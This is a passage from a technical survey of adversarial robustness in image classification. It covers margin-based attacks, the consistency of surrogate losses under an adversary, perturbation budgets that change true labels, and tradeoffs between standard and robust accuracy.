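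The new scheme weakens the theoretical case for holding the altered image fixed during an update. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the image maximises the same loss that the update lowers, but under the new scheme the image maximises a lead instead. A small change in the parameters can shift the image to a point with a different loss, and the update generally does not account for that effect. The equivalence with the 0-1 error also assumes an exact maximum, which gradient searches on deep networks do not guarantee.

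#### Results on CIFAR-10

Robey and colleagues first used the margin attack to test nine robust models from the RobustBench leaderboard. With 30 steps and no restarts, it gave estimates of robust accuracy 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points higher than those of AutoAttack, which took about five times as much computing time on average. AutoAttack already includes a search aimed at one wrong class at a time, which makes the close match less surprising. That search alone, also limited to 30 steps, came within 0.13 points of the margin attack on every model. The experiment is good evidence for searching class by class, an approach that Robey and colleagues trace to 2019 work by Gowal and colleagues, but it provides little evidence about how often an adversary goes wrong by maximising the cross-entropy.

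The training experiment is more directly relevant to step 5. Robey and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with either PGD or the margin attack, each with ten steps and a budget of 8/255. They tested both the checkpoint that did best on held-out validation images and the final one. APGD is the version of PGD in AutoAttack that adjusts its own step size.

| Training method | Checkpoint | Unchanged images | PGD, 40 steps | Margin attack | APGD |
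|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | best | 83.7% | 45.9% | 43.6% | 44.4% |
| PGD | last | 83.2% | 39.5% | 40.2% | 42.6% |
| Margin attack | best | 85.4% | 45.2% | 44.5% | 44.3% |
| Margin attack | last | 85.3% | 45.0% | 44.4% | 44.1% |

Under APGD, the two methods' best checkpoints are almost level, and the margin method leads by 1.5 points at the end of training. APGD found fewer mistakes than ordinary PGD in the final PGD-trained checkpoint, although it is normally the stronger attack. Attacks can only overstate robust accuracy, so the lowest figure in each row is the best available estimate. By that measure, the margin method leads by 0.7 points at the best checkpoint (44.3% against 43.6%) and by 4.7 points at the last (44.1% against 39.5%, with the gap calculated from unrounded figures).

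Most of the benefit therefore comes from avoiding robust overfitting, a fall in robust accuracy late in training. If the best checkpoint is kept, the method adds less than a point of robust accuracy and 1.7 points of standard accuracy, but it runs nine searches per image where PGD runs one. Robey and colleagues report no spread over repeated runs, so a gap of 0.7 points could be noise. If badly chosen training points were the main reason adversarially trained networks still make so many mistakes under attack, replacing those points should have helped much more.

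Increasing the number of steps in the margin attack from five to 20 raised the best checkpoint's accuracy under APGD from 41.4% to 45.3% but lowered its accuracy on unchanged images from 87.0% to 82.1%.

### Consistency with an adversary

With only two classes, the adversary that maximises the loss also minimises the margin, so the objection of Robey and colleagues does not apply. The worst-case loss can still be a poor guide to the worst-case error. To show this, theorists extend the notion of consistency to the worst case. A loss is consistent in this sense if any sequence of classifiers that drives the worst-case loss to its minimum also drives the worst-case error to its minimum.

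As in the linear case, the classifier predicts the sign of a score f(x), and the loss ℓ(m) depends only on the margin m = y·f(x) and never rises as the margin grows. The logistic and hinge losses both fit this description. Both are also convex, which means that the loss halfway between two margins is never more than the average of the losses at those margins. *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* notes that, without an adversary, a convex loss that is differentiable at zero is consistent exactly when its slope there is negative.

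Without an adversary, the proof treats each input separately. If x has label +1 with probability q, the best score for x is the m that minimises qℓ(m) + (1−q)ℓ(−m). The loss is calibrated if scores that come close to this minimum also come close to the lowest possible 0-1 error at x. Because the learner can set the score of each input separately, calibration at every input is enough for consistency. With an adversary, the worst-case loss at x depends on the scores throughout B(x), the set of inputs near x. These sets overlap, so the best scores around one input depend on the labels of others. Calibration is therefore still necessary for consistency, but no longer sufficient.

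Convex losses fail at calibration when both labels are equally likely (q = 1/2). The expected loss at a score of m is then ½ℓ(m) + ½ℓ(−m), which by convexity is never lower than ℓ(0). For the logistic loss, it is 0.69 at a score of zero and 0.81 at a score of 1 or −1. Minimising a convex loss therefore pushes the score towards zero, where the smallest change in the input can flip the prediction.

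### A coin-toss example

*The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (Frank and Niles-Weed, 2023) adapts a short proof from *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification*. In a slight variant of that proof, every input falls in a region so small that the adversary can move any point to any other, and a fair coin decides each label, independently of the input.

Every classifier gets at least half of these labels wrong, even without an adversary. A classifier that always predicts +1 gets exactly half wrong, and the adversary cannot increase its error because it makes the same prediction at every point in the region. The lowest possible worst-case error is therefore 1/2. The lowest possible worst-case logistic loss is ℓ(0) = log 2, or about 0.693, by the convexity argument.

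Now suppose a classifier gives a score of +1/n on the left half of the region and −1/n on the right half. The adversary moves inputs labelled +1 to the right half and inputs labelled −1 to the left half. Every prediction is then wrong, so the worst-case error is 1. But every margin is only −1/n, so the worst-case loss is ℓ(−1/n), which approaches log 2 as n grows. The table compares this split classifier with one that gives a score of +1/n everywhere.

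| n | Loss, split classifier | Error, split classifier | Loss, constant classifier | Error, constant classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.313 | 100% | 0.813 | 50% |
| 10 | 0.744 | 100% | 0.694 | 50% |
| 100 | 0.698 | 100% | 0.693 | 50% |

For each n, the constant classifier has the lower loss, so the loss ranks the two correctly when their scores are the same size. But the split classifier with n = 100 has a lower loss than the constant classifier with n = 1, despite having twice its error. As n grows, the two losses converge but the errors do not. This result depends on the adversary, because without one the split classifier would also get half of the labels wrong, which is the best any classifier can do.

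A score of zero everywhere reaches the minimum loss, but its error depends on how a zero score is classified. Awasthi and colleagues count zero as a mistake for both labels. *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* objects that this convention makes convex losses inconsistent even without an adversary. If all the data lie at a single point and a fair coin decides each label, the score that minimises the loss is zero, which has an error of 1 under this convention. The dispute doesn't affect the split classifier because none of its scores is zero.

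### From linear models to all classifiers

Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2020), in the corrigendum to *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification*, prove that no convex loss is calibrated for the worst-case error of linear classifiers. They also illustrate the effect by fitting one line to simulated data with a hinge loss, which is convex, and another with a ramp loss, which levels off for large mistakes. The hinge-loss line made fewer ordinary errors, but 10.4% of the points lay within 0.1 of it, compared with 1.2% for the ramp-loss line. An adversary able to move points by 0.1 could push these points across the line.

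Bao and colleagues claimed in the original version of the paper that calibrated losses such as the ramp are also consistent. Awasthi and colleagues disproved this by constructing a distribution on a disc in which noise flips the labels at different rates in different places. One straight boundary has the lowest worst-case error, but minimising the surrogate leads to a boundary far from it. Without assumptions about the data, no continuous loss of this type is consistent for linear classifiers. Bao and colleagues withdrew the claim in the corrigendum.

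Awasthi and colleagues also extended the negative result on calibration to networks with one layer of ReLU units, using the worst-case convex losses that practitioners minimise. *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* extended it to all measurable functions, which for practical purposes means every classifier one could write down, so a richer model does not solve the problem.

Some non-convex losses also fail. The sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + e^m), satisfies ℓ(m) + ℓ(−m) = 1 for every m, so when both labels are equally likely, a score near zero has the same expected loss as any other. *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* proposed shifting the curve right by τ > 0, which gives 1/(1 + e^(m−τ)). With τ = 1, the expected loss is 0.73 at a score of zero and close to 0.50 at very large scores of either sign. The paper proved that such losses are calibrated and conjectured that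 they are consistent.

Frank and Niles-Weed confirmed the conjecture and found the exact condition. For continuous, non-negative losses that never rise with the margin and approach zero for large margins, a loss is consistent for every data distribution if and only if

$$\inf_{m}\ \tfrac12\,\ell(m)+\tfrac12\,\ell(-m)\;<\;\ell(0)$$

The condition requires that, when both labels are equally likely, some nonzero score has a lower average loss than a score of zero. Scores then stay at least a fixed distance from zero as the worst-case loss approaches its minimum, except on a vanishing share of the inputs under the adversary's best attack. This rules out sequences like the split classifiers. No convex loss meets the condition.

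For one such loss, the ρ-margin loss, the guarantee does not require taking a limit. This loss is 1 for negative margins, falls linearly to 0 at a margin of ρ, and is 0 for larger margins. Frank and Niles-Weed prove that any classifier's worst-case error is no further above its lowest possible value than the classifier's worst-case ρ-margin loss is above its own. This follows because the two lowest values are equal and the loss is never smaller than the error. In the coin-toss example, the split classifier has a worst-case ρ-margin loss of 1 for every n, while the lowest possible value is 1/2, so the loss shows that the classifier is not optimal.

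The ρ-margin loss is still not a good training objective, because it is flat for every negative margin and so gives gradient descent no direction in which to improve on a misclassified point. Practitioners replaced the 0-1 error because it has the same defect. The consistency guarantee also assumes a search over all measurable functions, so it does not contradict the failure of every continuous loss for linear classifiers, and it may not hold for a network of fixed size.

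### When convex losses are consistent

A loss counts as inconsistent if it fails for even one distribution, and the coin toss is an extreme case. Several results identify distributions for which the usual convex losses are consistent.

The simplest case is data on which some classifier has a worst-case error of zero. *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* proves that, for such data, any margin loss that is calibrated without an adversary is also consistent when there is one. Two classes that lie more than 2ε apart meet this condition, because no input can be a permitted perturbation of examples from both.

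Bao and colleagues relax the requirement of error-free data for linear classifiers. Convex losses can be calibrated under Massart's noise condition, which keeps the probability of each label at least a fixed distance from 1/2 at every input. The condition excludes inputs whose two labels are almost equally likely, which draw scores towards zero. However, calibration alone does not establish consistency for linear classifiers.

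*Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) shows that, for distributions that have a density, a convex loss that is consistent without an adversary remains consistent when there is one if and only if the classifier with the lowest worst-case error is essentially unique. Two optimal classifiers count as the same if every way of labelling the inputs on which they disagree gives an optimal classifier. The coin-toss example has no unique optimum in this sense. Always predicting +1 and always predicting −1 are both optimal, but the split classifier, which agrees with each of them on half of the region, is the worst possible.

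The same thing can happen with less artificial data. Suppose that two classes are equally common and each follows a bell curve on a line, with the same spread and with means 2 apart. Frank shows that the optimum is unique if and only if the budget is below 1, half the distance between the means. With a standard deviation of 1 and a budget of 1.1, a boundary at the midpoint has a worst-case error of 54%, while always giving the same answer has an error of 50%. Either answer will do, so there are two optimal classifiers, and convex losses are inconsistent. If the two curves instead have the same mean and different spreads, the optimum is unique for every budget.

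Frank cites a distribution that has a unique best ordinary classifier but more than one best robust classifier at every positive budget, however small. In October 2024 she described determining when well-behaved distributions have a unique optimum as an open problem, and her methods for finding all the optimal classifiers worked only in one dimension.

Awasthi and colleagues suggest that the lack of a principled surrogate may help explain why robust accuracy is so much lower than standard accuracy in practice. The theorems show that such a failure is possible, but not that it occurs on image datasets. Researchers try to choose image budgets small enough that no permitted perturbation changes the right answer. If they succeeded for every image, two images from different classes could never lie within 2ε of each other, because the image halfway between them would be a permitted perturbation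 of both and would need two right answers. With two classes, some classifier would then have a worst-case error of zero, and the logistic loss would be consistent. The inconsistency of convex losses would matter only for budgets large enough to make the right answer ambiguous.

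## When a permitted perturbation changes the right answer

The min-max objective gives every point of B(x) the label of x. If a permitted perturbation turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, training still pushes the network to answer 3. A network that answers 5 has failed under some definitions of failure but not others, and researchers have used at least three.

### Three definitions of failure

Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, classify the definitions by what the prediction at the perturbed input x′ must differ from. With f for the classifier and O for the labelling oracle, the adversary succeeds on x if B(x) contains an x′ for which

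- f(x′) ≠ f(x), so the classifier changes its own prediction ("prediction change")
- f(x′) ≠ O(x), so the prediction differs from the original input's label ("corrupted instance")
- f(x′) ≠ O(x′), so the prediction is wrong for the perturbed input itself ("error region")

The worst-case error uses the original input's label. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, call it the constant-in-the-ball risk, because a classifier avoids failure on x only by giving the same answer throughout B(x). They call the error rate measured against the true label at x′ the exact-in-the-ball risk.

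The three definitions agree if the classifier classifies x correctly and no permitted perturbation changes the right answer. Otherwise, they can disagree widely. Suppose the inputs are the numbers −3, −1, 1 and 3, equally common, and the right answer is "positive" for numbers above zero and "negative" for the rest. The table gives the share of inputs on which the adversary succeeds against two classifiers, one that is always correct and one that always answers "positive".

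| Classifier | Largest move | Against its own prediction | Against the original label | Against the true label at x′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always correct | 2 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Always "positive" | 2 | 0% | 50% | 75% |
| Always correct | 4 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Always "positive" | 4 | 0% | 50% | 100% |

Judged by the original label, the correct classifier is wrong when the adversary moves 1 to −1, even though "negative" is the right answer there. If the adversary can move inputs by up to 4, the classifier that ignores its input has a lower constant-in-the-ball risk than the correct one, so minimising that risk would favour it. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) describes the extreme case, in which the adversary can reach the whole input space. A constant function then minimises the constant-in-the-ball risk, while the correct function minimises the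 exact-in-the-ball risk.

Even a tiny perturbation budget can be too large for some tasks. Gourdeau and colleagues consider the task of deciding whether a chosen group of bits in a string contains an odd number of ones. Flipping any bit in the group changes the right answer, so the correct function has a constant-in-the-ball risk of 100% once the adversary may flip one bit.

The choice of definition can also make a bad classifier look robust. Diochnos and colleagues study rules that answer "yes" only if every bit on some list is 1, with random strings as inputs. If the correct rule lists 5 bits and the learned rule lists 100, their formulas imply that an adversary needs about 50 flips on average to change the learned rule's answer, because about half of the 100 bits are 0 and all of them must become 1. But the adversary needs at most six flips to cause a mistake. Setting the correct rule's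 five bits to 1 makes the right answer "yes", while the learned rule almost always still answers "no".

Both papers prefer to judge a prediction by the true label at x′, although training data do not supply it.

### Sensitivity and invariance

Tramèr and colleagues distinguish two kinds of mistake near an input x that the model classifies correctly. In a sensitivity adversarial example, the usual kind, a permitted change to x changes the model's prediction but not the label people would give. In an invariance adversarial example, a permitted change leads people to give a new label, but the model keeps the old one. The min-max objective counts the old label as correct in both cases, so a model that recognised the new label in an invariance example would incur a high loss.

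Invariance adversarial examples exist within the budget only if some permitted perturbation changes the right answer. Whether one does depends on how distance is measured. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with the oracle if every input is closer to all inputs with the same label than to any input with a different label. Pixel distances do not meet this condition. In one of their illustrations, a perturbation of Euclidean length 19 replaces a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, while random noise of the same length is imperceptible.

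They argue that with a misaligned distance no single budget rules out both kinds of mistake:

1. Let x₂ be the closest input to x that has a different label, and let ε* be its distance from x.
2. If the distance is misaligned at x, some input x₁ has the same label as x but lies farther away than x₂.
3. With a budget below ε*, x₁ lies outside B(x). A model can have no worst-case error at x and still misclassify x₁.
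4. With a budget of ε* or more, x₂ lies inside B(x). A model with no worst-case error at x must give x₂ the label of x, which is wrong.

A budget that is too large is worse than one that is too small, because it forces any model that meets the objective to make a mistake. With a small budget, a model that generalises well may still classify x₁ correctly, although the objective does not require it to. ε* also differs from input to input, so a budget that suits one image may be too large for another.

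An aligned distance would remove the problem, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing one is as hard as solving the classification task. With an aligned distance and one labelled example of each class, a classifier can assign any new input to the class of the nearest example. This is always right, because the example from the input's own class is closer than all the others. Conversely, a perfect classifier gives an aligned distance, which is 0 between two inputs in the same class and 1 between two inputs in different classes.

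The lemma concerns distances that sort all inputs correctly. A perturbation set that only preserves the right answer is much easier to find, because a small enough budget is enough for any input that isn't on the border between two classes. However, such a set leaves out most harmless changes.

### The MNIST experiment

Tramèr and colleagues tested how often permitted perturbations change the label on MNIST, where networks can withstand unusually large ones. For each test digit, their algorithm rotated, shifted, sheared and resized training digits of other classes to find a close match, then altered the test digit to resemble the match as closely as the budget allowed. They made 100 images this way for each attack. One author also altered 50 digits by hand, using an image editor that enforced the limits.

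Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. A digit received a new label only if at least 70% of labellers agreed on it. Everyone gave the same label to 98 of 100 unaltered digits.

| Largest change to any pixel (scale 0 to 1) | Labels changed, automated | Labels changed, by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

Another automated attack, which changed only a few pixels but could change them by any amount, succeeded on 55% of digits. The median successful image differed from its original in 25 of 784 pixels.

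A network by Zhang and colleagues comes with a proof that, for at least 87% of test digits, no perturbation of up to 0.4 can move its prediction away from the original label. On the 100 automated images at that budget, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on only 60% of the images (63% in the paper's detailed results). On the hand-made images, it agreed with people on 12%. A model that always gave the original label would do about as well, since people had given new labels to 37% of the automated images and 88% of the hand-made ones. The proof is correct, but it only guarantees agreement with the original label, even when the perturbation has changed the right answer.

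Networks without adversarial training did better on the altered digits. At a budget of 0.3, one such network agreed with the people on 33% of the images whose label had changed, while one trained against PGD agreed on none. The samples are small, but a later experiment had a similar result. In *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) tested a network before and after adversarial training on 100 hand-made images from Tramèr and colleagues. Its accuracy fell from 80.0% to 57.9%.

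Rauter and colleagues then trained a network on PGD examples together with 500 invariance adversarial examples labelled by ten people. It correctly classified 71.0% of the hand-made images and 79.0% of digits under PGD, the latter compared with 88.9% for adversarial training alone. When they used the algorithm's labels instead of human ones to train an ordinary network further, its accuracy on unaltered digits fell from 99.9% to 7.9%.

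A network can ignore meaningful changes and still do well on the test set if another feature of the data almost always matches the right answer. Tramèr and colleagues show this with an artificial dataset, and a simplified version needs only two features. The first feature is +½ or −½, and its sign is the right answer. The second is +1 or −1 and has the same sign as the first in 99% of the data. A classifier that uses only the second feature has a robust accuracy of 99% at a budget of 0.99, because no permitted change can flip that feature's sign. But a change of slightly more than ½ flips the first feature, and with it the right answer, while the prediction stays the same. The classifier therefore has a worst-case error of 1% by the usual measure, even though every input has a point within the budget that the classifier gets wrong.

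Tramèr and colleagues suggest that the number of bright pixels in an MNIST image is such a feature. It predicts the digit 8 fairly well in the dataset, though presumably not in handwriting generally. Rotating and shifting the digits during training made the robust networks agree with people more often, but those trained with large perturbation budgets still did worse than a network without adversarial training.

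### Whether the usual image budgets preserve the label

MNIST budgets are unusually large. The usual budget for colour images, 8/255, is about 0.03 on the same scale, and one could argue that such small changes don't alter the right answer. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) take this view in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, where they write that the perturbations that fool networks do not fool people. Some researchers adjust the budget to the data. *SORA* (2026) lowers it to 3/255 for greyscale images of tissue to avoid accidentally changing the true label.

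The CIFAR-10 evidence that Tramèr and colleagues cite doesn't refute this reply, because it concerns perturbations of 25/255 and 32/255. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues tested the reply at 8/255. They trained a CIFAR-10 network to a robust accuracy of 73.71%, a record at the time, and collected the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled it. Three members of the research team and the image-capable language model GPT-4 classified each attacked image and rated their confidence as low or high. The three people then classified the unaltered versions.

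Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid. In 39% of the invalid images, most raters chose the same wrong label as the network, so the attack had in effect produced an object of another class. The rest showed no clear object. A fixed label fits these images poorly too, because it cannot reflect perturbations that only make the right answer less certain.

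The reply is therefore right for most images but not all. Invalid images make up about 7% of the test set and 28% of the network's measured failures. The other 1,902 failures are on images that the raters could still recognise. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49%.

These figures are rough because the raters were few and knew the dataset, and the label rule counts some lucky guesses as recognition. AutoAttack also targets the network, not people, so it may have missed label-changing perturbations of other images. But an image that AutoAttack made unrecognisable may also have a recognisable perturbed version that fools the network, in which case dropping the image from the test would hide a real weakness.

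Bartoldson and colleagues also estimate that people would classify 90.46% of all the attacked test images correctly. This assumes that people would make no mistakes on the 7,371 images that the network got right, which were not shown to them. The estimate implies that people's accuracy on the other 2,629 was about 64%. The paper reports that this is 25% below their accuracy on the unaltered versions, so they must also have misclassified more than a tenth of those. Some of the human error therefore comes from small, unclear photographs rather than the attack.

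#### The predicted ceiling

The human study was meant to explain a ceiling that Bartoldson and colleagues had found by extrapolation. They trained networks of eight sizes on up to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images and fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts the loss from the size of the network and of the dataset. For synthetic images of perfect quality, it is

$$L(N,D)=\frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}}+\frac{9.89}{D^{0.23}}+0.48$$

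where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The loss L combines the loss on ordinary test images with a term for attacked ones. A straight-line fit then converts it into accuracy under attack, as 1.2575 − 0.7496·L. The table applies both formulas.

| Parameters | Training images | Predicted loss | Predicted accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 316 million | 100 million | 0.68 | 74% |
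| 316 billion | 100 billion | 0.52 | 87% |
| No limit | No limit | 0.48 | 90% |

Making both the network and the dataset a thousand times larger takes about a million times as much computation and gains about 12 points. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human accuracy would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of 2024.

The match between the 90% ceiling and the human estimate of 90.46% is suggestive at best, though they see it as a sign that invalid images cause the ceiling. Their best network reached about 74%, roughly 16 points below the ceiling. A second formula they fitted to the same experiments levels off at a loss of 0.52, which converts to 87%. The constant term also includes any error that this training method cannot remove, whatever the cause.

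#### Evidence from other attacks

The network that an adversary attacks strongly affects whether the perturbation changes the label for people. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) perturbed ImageNet photographs to fool different networks. They showed each result to online participants for a fifth of a second and asked them to choose among nine kinds of animal. Perturbations designed against an ordinary network had almost no effect on people. With perturbations of the same size designed against an adversarially trained network, about 90% of the answers did not name the original animal. Showing the images for up to 0.8 seconds made little difference.

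That experiment used a Euclidean budget of 30, ten times the budget used to train the network, so it doesn't show that the usual ImageNet budgets change labels. But it does suggest why the problem was hard to see in early work. An adversary can fool an ordinary network with patterns that mean nothing to people, but has to draw features of another class to fool a robust one. So the assumption that labels stay fixed becomes less safe as adversarial training improves. Bartoldson and colleagues describe an example from training in which the ten-step attack turned a horse into something that could pass for a dog, while the network still had to learn the label "horse".

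*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports a similar effect on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. Perturbations within 8/255 that fooled a robust model "not infrequently" also changed what people saw. The paper gives no count or controlled comparison, so the 727 images remain the best available estimate at this budget.

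### Budgets that are too small

Shrinking the budget until no permitted perturbation changes the right answer leads to the opposite error. Adversarial training may then give little protection against perturbations just outside the set, so the network can change its prediction even though the right answer stays the same. Tramèr and colleagues trained MNIST networks with four budgets, attacked each network with PGD, and scored the predictions against the original labels.

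| Training budget | Accuracy at 0.3 | Accuracy at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 6% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 92% | 7% |
| 0.4 | 93% | 90% |

The network trained at 0.3 fails on 93% of digits at 0.4. Most of those digits are probably still readable, since even the automated attack designed to change the label people assign succeeded on only 37% at that budget. Training at 0.4 fixes these failures, but it also trains the network to ignore perturbations like the hand-made ones, which changed the label of 88% of digits. MNIST thus illustrates the argument that no single budget avoids both errors.

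A single network can have both problems. The network trained at 0.2 has almost no resistance to PGD at 0.3, yet it makes more mistakes than an ordinary network on invariance adversarial examples at 0.3 and above. Its robustness ends near its training budget, but it still ignores meaningful changes larger than that budget. A small budget therefore reduces the number of wrong labels in training but does not guarantee that the network will respond to real changes of class.

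*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) calls it an open question whether robustness to small perturbations helps at all with larger changes that preserve the label. Farther from the data, networks make confident predictions that people would not. Salvatore and colleagues started from random noise and altered it until a CIFAR-10 network assigned a chosen class a probability above 90%. For an ordinary network, the resulting images varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 dimensions, while real photographs of a class varied in about 10 by the same measure. Across 18 networks, the images varied in fewer dimensions when the network had higher robust accuracy, but even the most robust network assigned the class to vast numbers of images that people would not put in it.

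## Accuracy lost even with unlimited data

With unlimited training data, a model that can represent any function and an exact search for the worst perturbation, adversarial training could reach the exact minimiser of the worst-case loss. That minimiser can still have lower standard accuracy than a classifier trained without an adversary. Its probabilities can also be wrong, even when its predictions are the best possible.

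### Two inputs that the adversary can swap

Suppose there are only two inputs, a and b, which are equally common and lie in each other's perturbation sets. Labels are partly random, as when people disagree about a blurred photograph. The Bayes classifier, which picks the more probable label at each input, has the highest possible standard accuracy.

A model gives class 1 the probabilities p_a and p_b. If the label is 1, the adversary presents whichever input has the lower probability, and if the label is 0, whichever has the higher. With π for the overall share of label 1, the average worst-case cross-entropy is

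$$-\pi\log\min(p_a,p_b)\;-\;(1-\pi)\log\big(1-\max(p_a,p_b)\big)$$

Any gap between p_a and p_b only helps the adversary, so the best model gives the same probability at both inputs, and the best common value is π.

| True probability of class 1 at a, b | Model's probabilities | Worst-case loss | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.6 | 0.9, 0.6 | 0.96 | 75% | 75% |
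| 0.9, 0.6 | 0.75, 0.75 | 0.56 | 75% | 75% |
| 0.9, 0.4 | 0.9, 0.4 | 1.40 | 75% | 0% |
| 0.9, 0.4 | 0.65, 0.65 | 0.65 | 65% | 65% |

When the true probabilities are 0.9 and 0.6, the minimiser predicts class 1 at both inputs, as the Bayes classifier does, but its probabilities are wrong. A user who acts only when the probability exceeds 0.8 should act on input a, but would not if they relied on the minimiser's probabilities.

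When the true probabilities of label 1 are 0.9 at a and 0.4 at b, the Bayes classifier answers 1 at a and 0 at b, so the adversary can always present whichever input makes the classifier's answer wrong. The minimiser answers 1 everywhere, which lowers standard accuracy by 10 points and raises robust accuracy by 65. The minimiser also has the lowest possible worst-case error, so the surrogate loss does not cause the drop in standard accuracy. If the original label still counts as correct after a swap, the minimiser is more accurate than the Bayes classifier once an adversary alters more than about 13% of the inputs.

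*Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (Suggala, Prasad and colleagues, 2018) gives a condition that distinguishes the two cases. The Bayes classifier must give the same label throughout B(x) for every input x, except on a set of inputs with probability zero. The Bayes classifier's worst-case error then equals its ordinary error, which is the lowest any classifier can achieve, so every classifier with the lowest worst-case error also has the highest standard accuracy.

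The condition is sufficient but not necessary. It fails at every budget for Frank's two bell curves with means 2 apart, because some inputs lie close to the midpoint. The midpoint is still the best boundary for budgets below 1, with or without an adversary. It gives a standard accuracy of 84% when the standard deviation is 1. Above a budget of 1, always giving the same answer is the best strategy against the adversary, and standard accuracy falls to 50%.

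### One reliable feature and many weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues prove in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) that a similar conflict can arise at a very small budget when the input has many features. In their example, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of the other d features follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

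With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.04, a single weak feature has the right sign only 51.6% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.04y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right more than 99.99% of the time. But an adversary who can move every feature by 0.08 can shift that average from about 0.04y to about −0.04y, which makes its sign almost always wrong. The same adversary cannot flip the first feature, because its two values are 2 apart. A classifier that uses only the first feature therefore has 95% accuracy, both standard and robust.

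The theorem covers every classifier. If the standard accuracy is at least 1 − δ and the budget is at least 2η, the robust accuracy is at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With p = 0.95, robust accuracy is at most 19δ. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy (δ = 0.01) therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% (δ = 0.04) has at most 76%.

1. The first feature is wrong in 5% of the data. A classifier that makes errors on only 1% of all inputs misclassifies at most a fifth of these.
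2. If the first feature of an input is right and the adversary shifts all the weak ones by 2η, the result is distributed exactly like an unaltered input of the other class whose first feature is wrong.
3. The classifier gets at least four fifths of those unaltered inputs right, so it gives at least four fifths of the shifted inputs the other class's label. It keeps the original label on a fifth at most.
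4. Inputs whose first feature is right make up 95% of the data, and a fifth of 95% is 19%.

A classifier could instead make its errors on other inputs, but it would gain less robust accuracy. This argument does not depend on the size of the training set.

Tsipras and colleagues also calculate the effect of training a support vector machine, a linear classifier that uses the hinge loss, on unlimited data from a distribution like the one above. Ordinary training gives it a standard accuracy above 99% and a robust accuracy below 1%. Minimising the worst-case loss gives it 95% on both. A linear classifier trained on MNIST behaved similarly. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels only weakly correlated with the label, but adversarial training did not. Including such pixels in ordinary training raised standard accuracy and reduced robustness.

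Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, object that the perturbations in this construction change the Bayes classifier's answer, which imperceptible changes to images normally do not. In the numerical example, the shifted weak features heavily outweigh the first feature, so the most probable label at the perturbed input is wrong. The construction therefore resembles the two-point case with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4. Tsipras and colleagues instead interpret the weak features as patterns that people do not respond to. Under this interpretation, a person who looks only at the first feature would give the perturbed input the same label as before.

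The conflict also appears in transformers. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) studies simplified versions that classify an input using labelled examples supplied with it. The data in each class again follow a bell curve, and adversarial training still lowers standard accuracy with infinitely many training tasks and infinitely many examples per task.

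### Classes that lie far apart

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) argues that robustness need not reduce accuracy on standard image datasets. It calls a distribution r-separated if any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart, and proves that such a distribution admits a classifier with 100% standard accuracy and 100% robust accuracy at budget r. The classifier assigns each input to the class with the nearest member. If an adversary moves x by less than r, the result is still within r of x's own class and, by the triangle inequality, more than r from every other class, so the classifier still labels it correctly.

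Yang and colleagues then measured the largest difference in any pixel value between each pair of images from different classes. The table gives the smallest of these distances. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet uses a subset of ImageNet's classes. For these two datasets, they excluded a few duplicated or very noisy images.

| Dataset | Budget ε | Separation needed, 2ε | Between training images | Between test and training images |
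|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

Both theorems are correct, but their assumptions are incompatible. Tsipras and colleagues assume that the classes overlap. In their distribution, the first feature sometimes indicates the wrong class and the normal distributions are unbounded, so inputs from the two classes can lie arbitrarily close together. Yang and colleagues assume that the classes don't overlap and that the labels involve no randomness.

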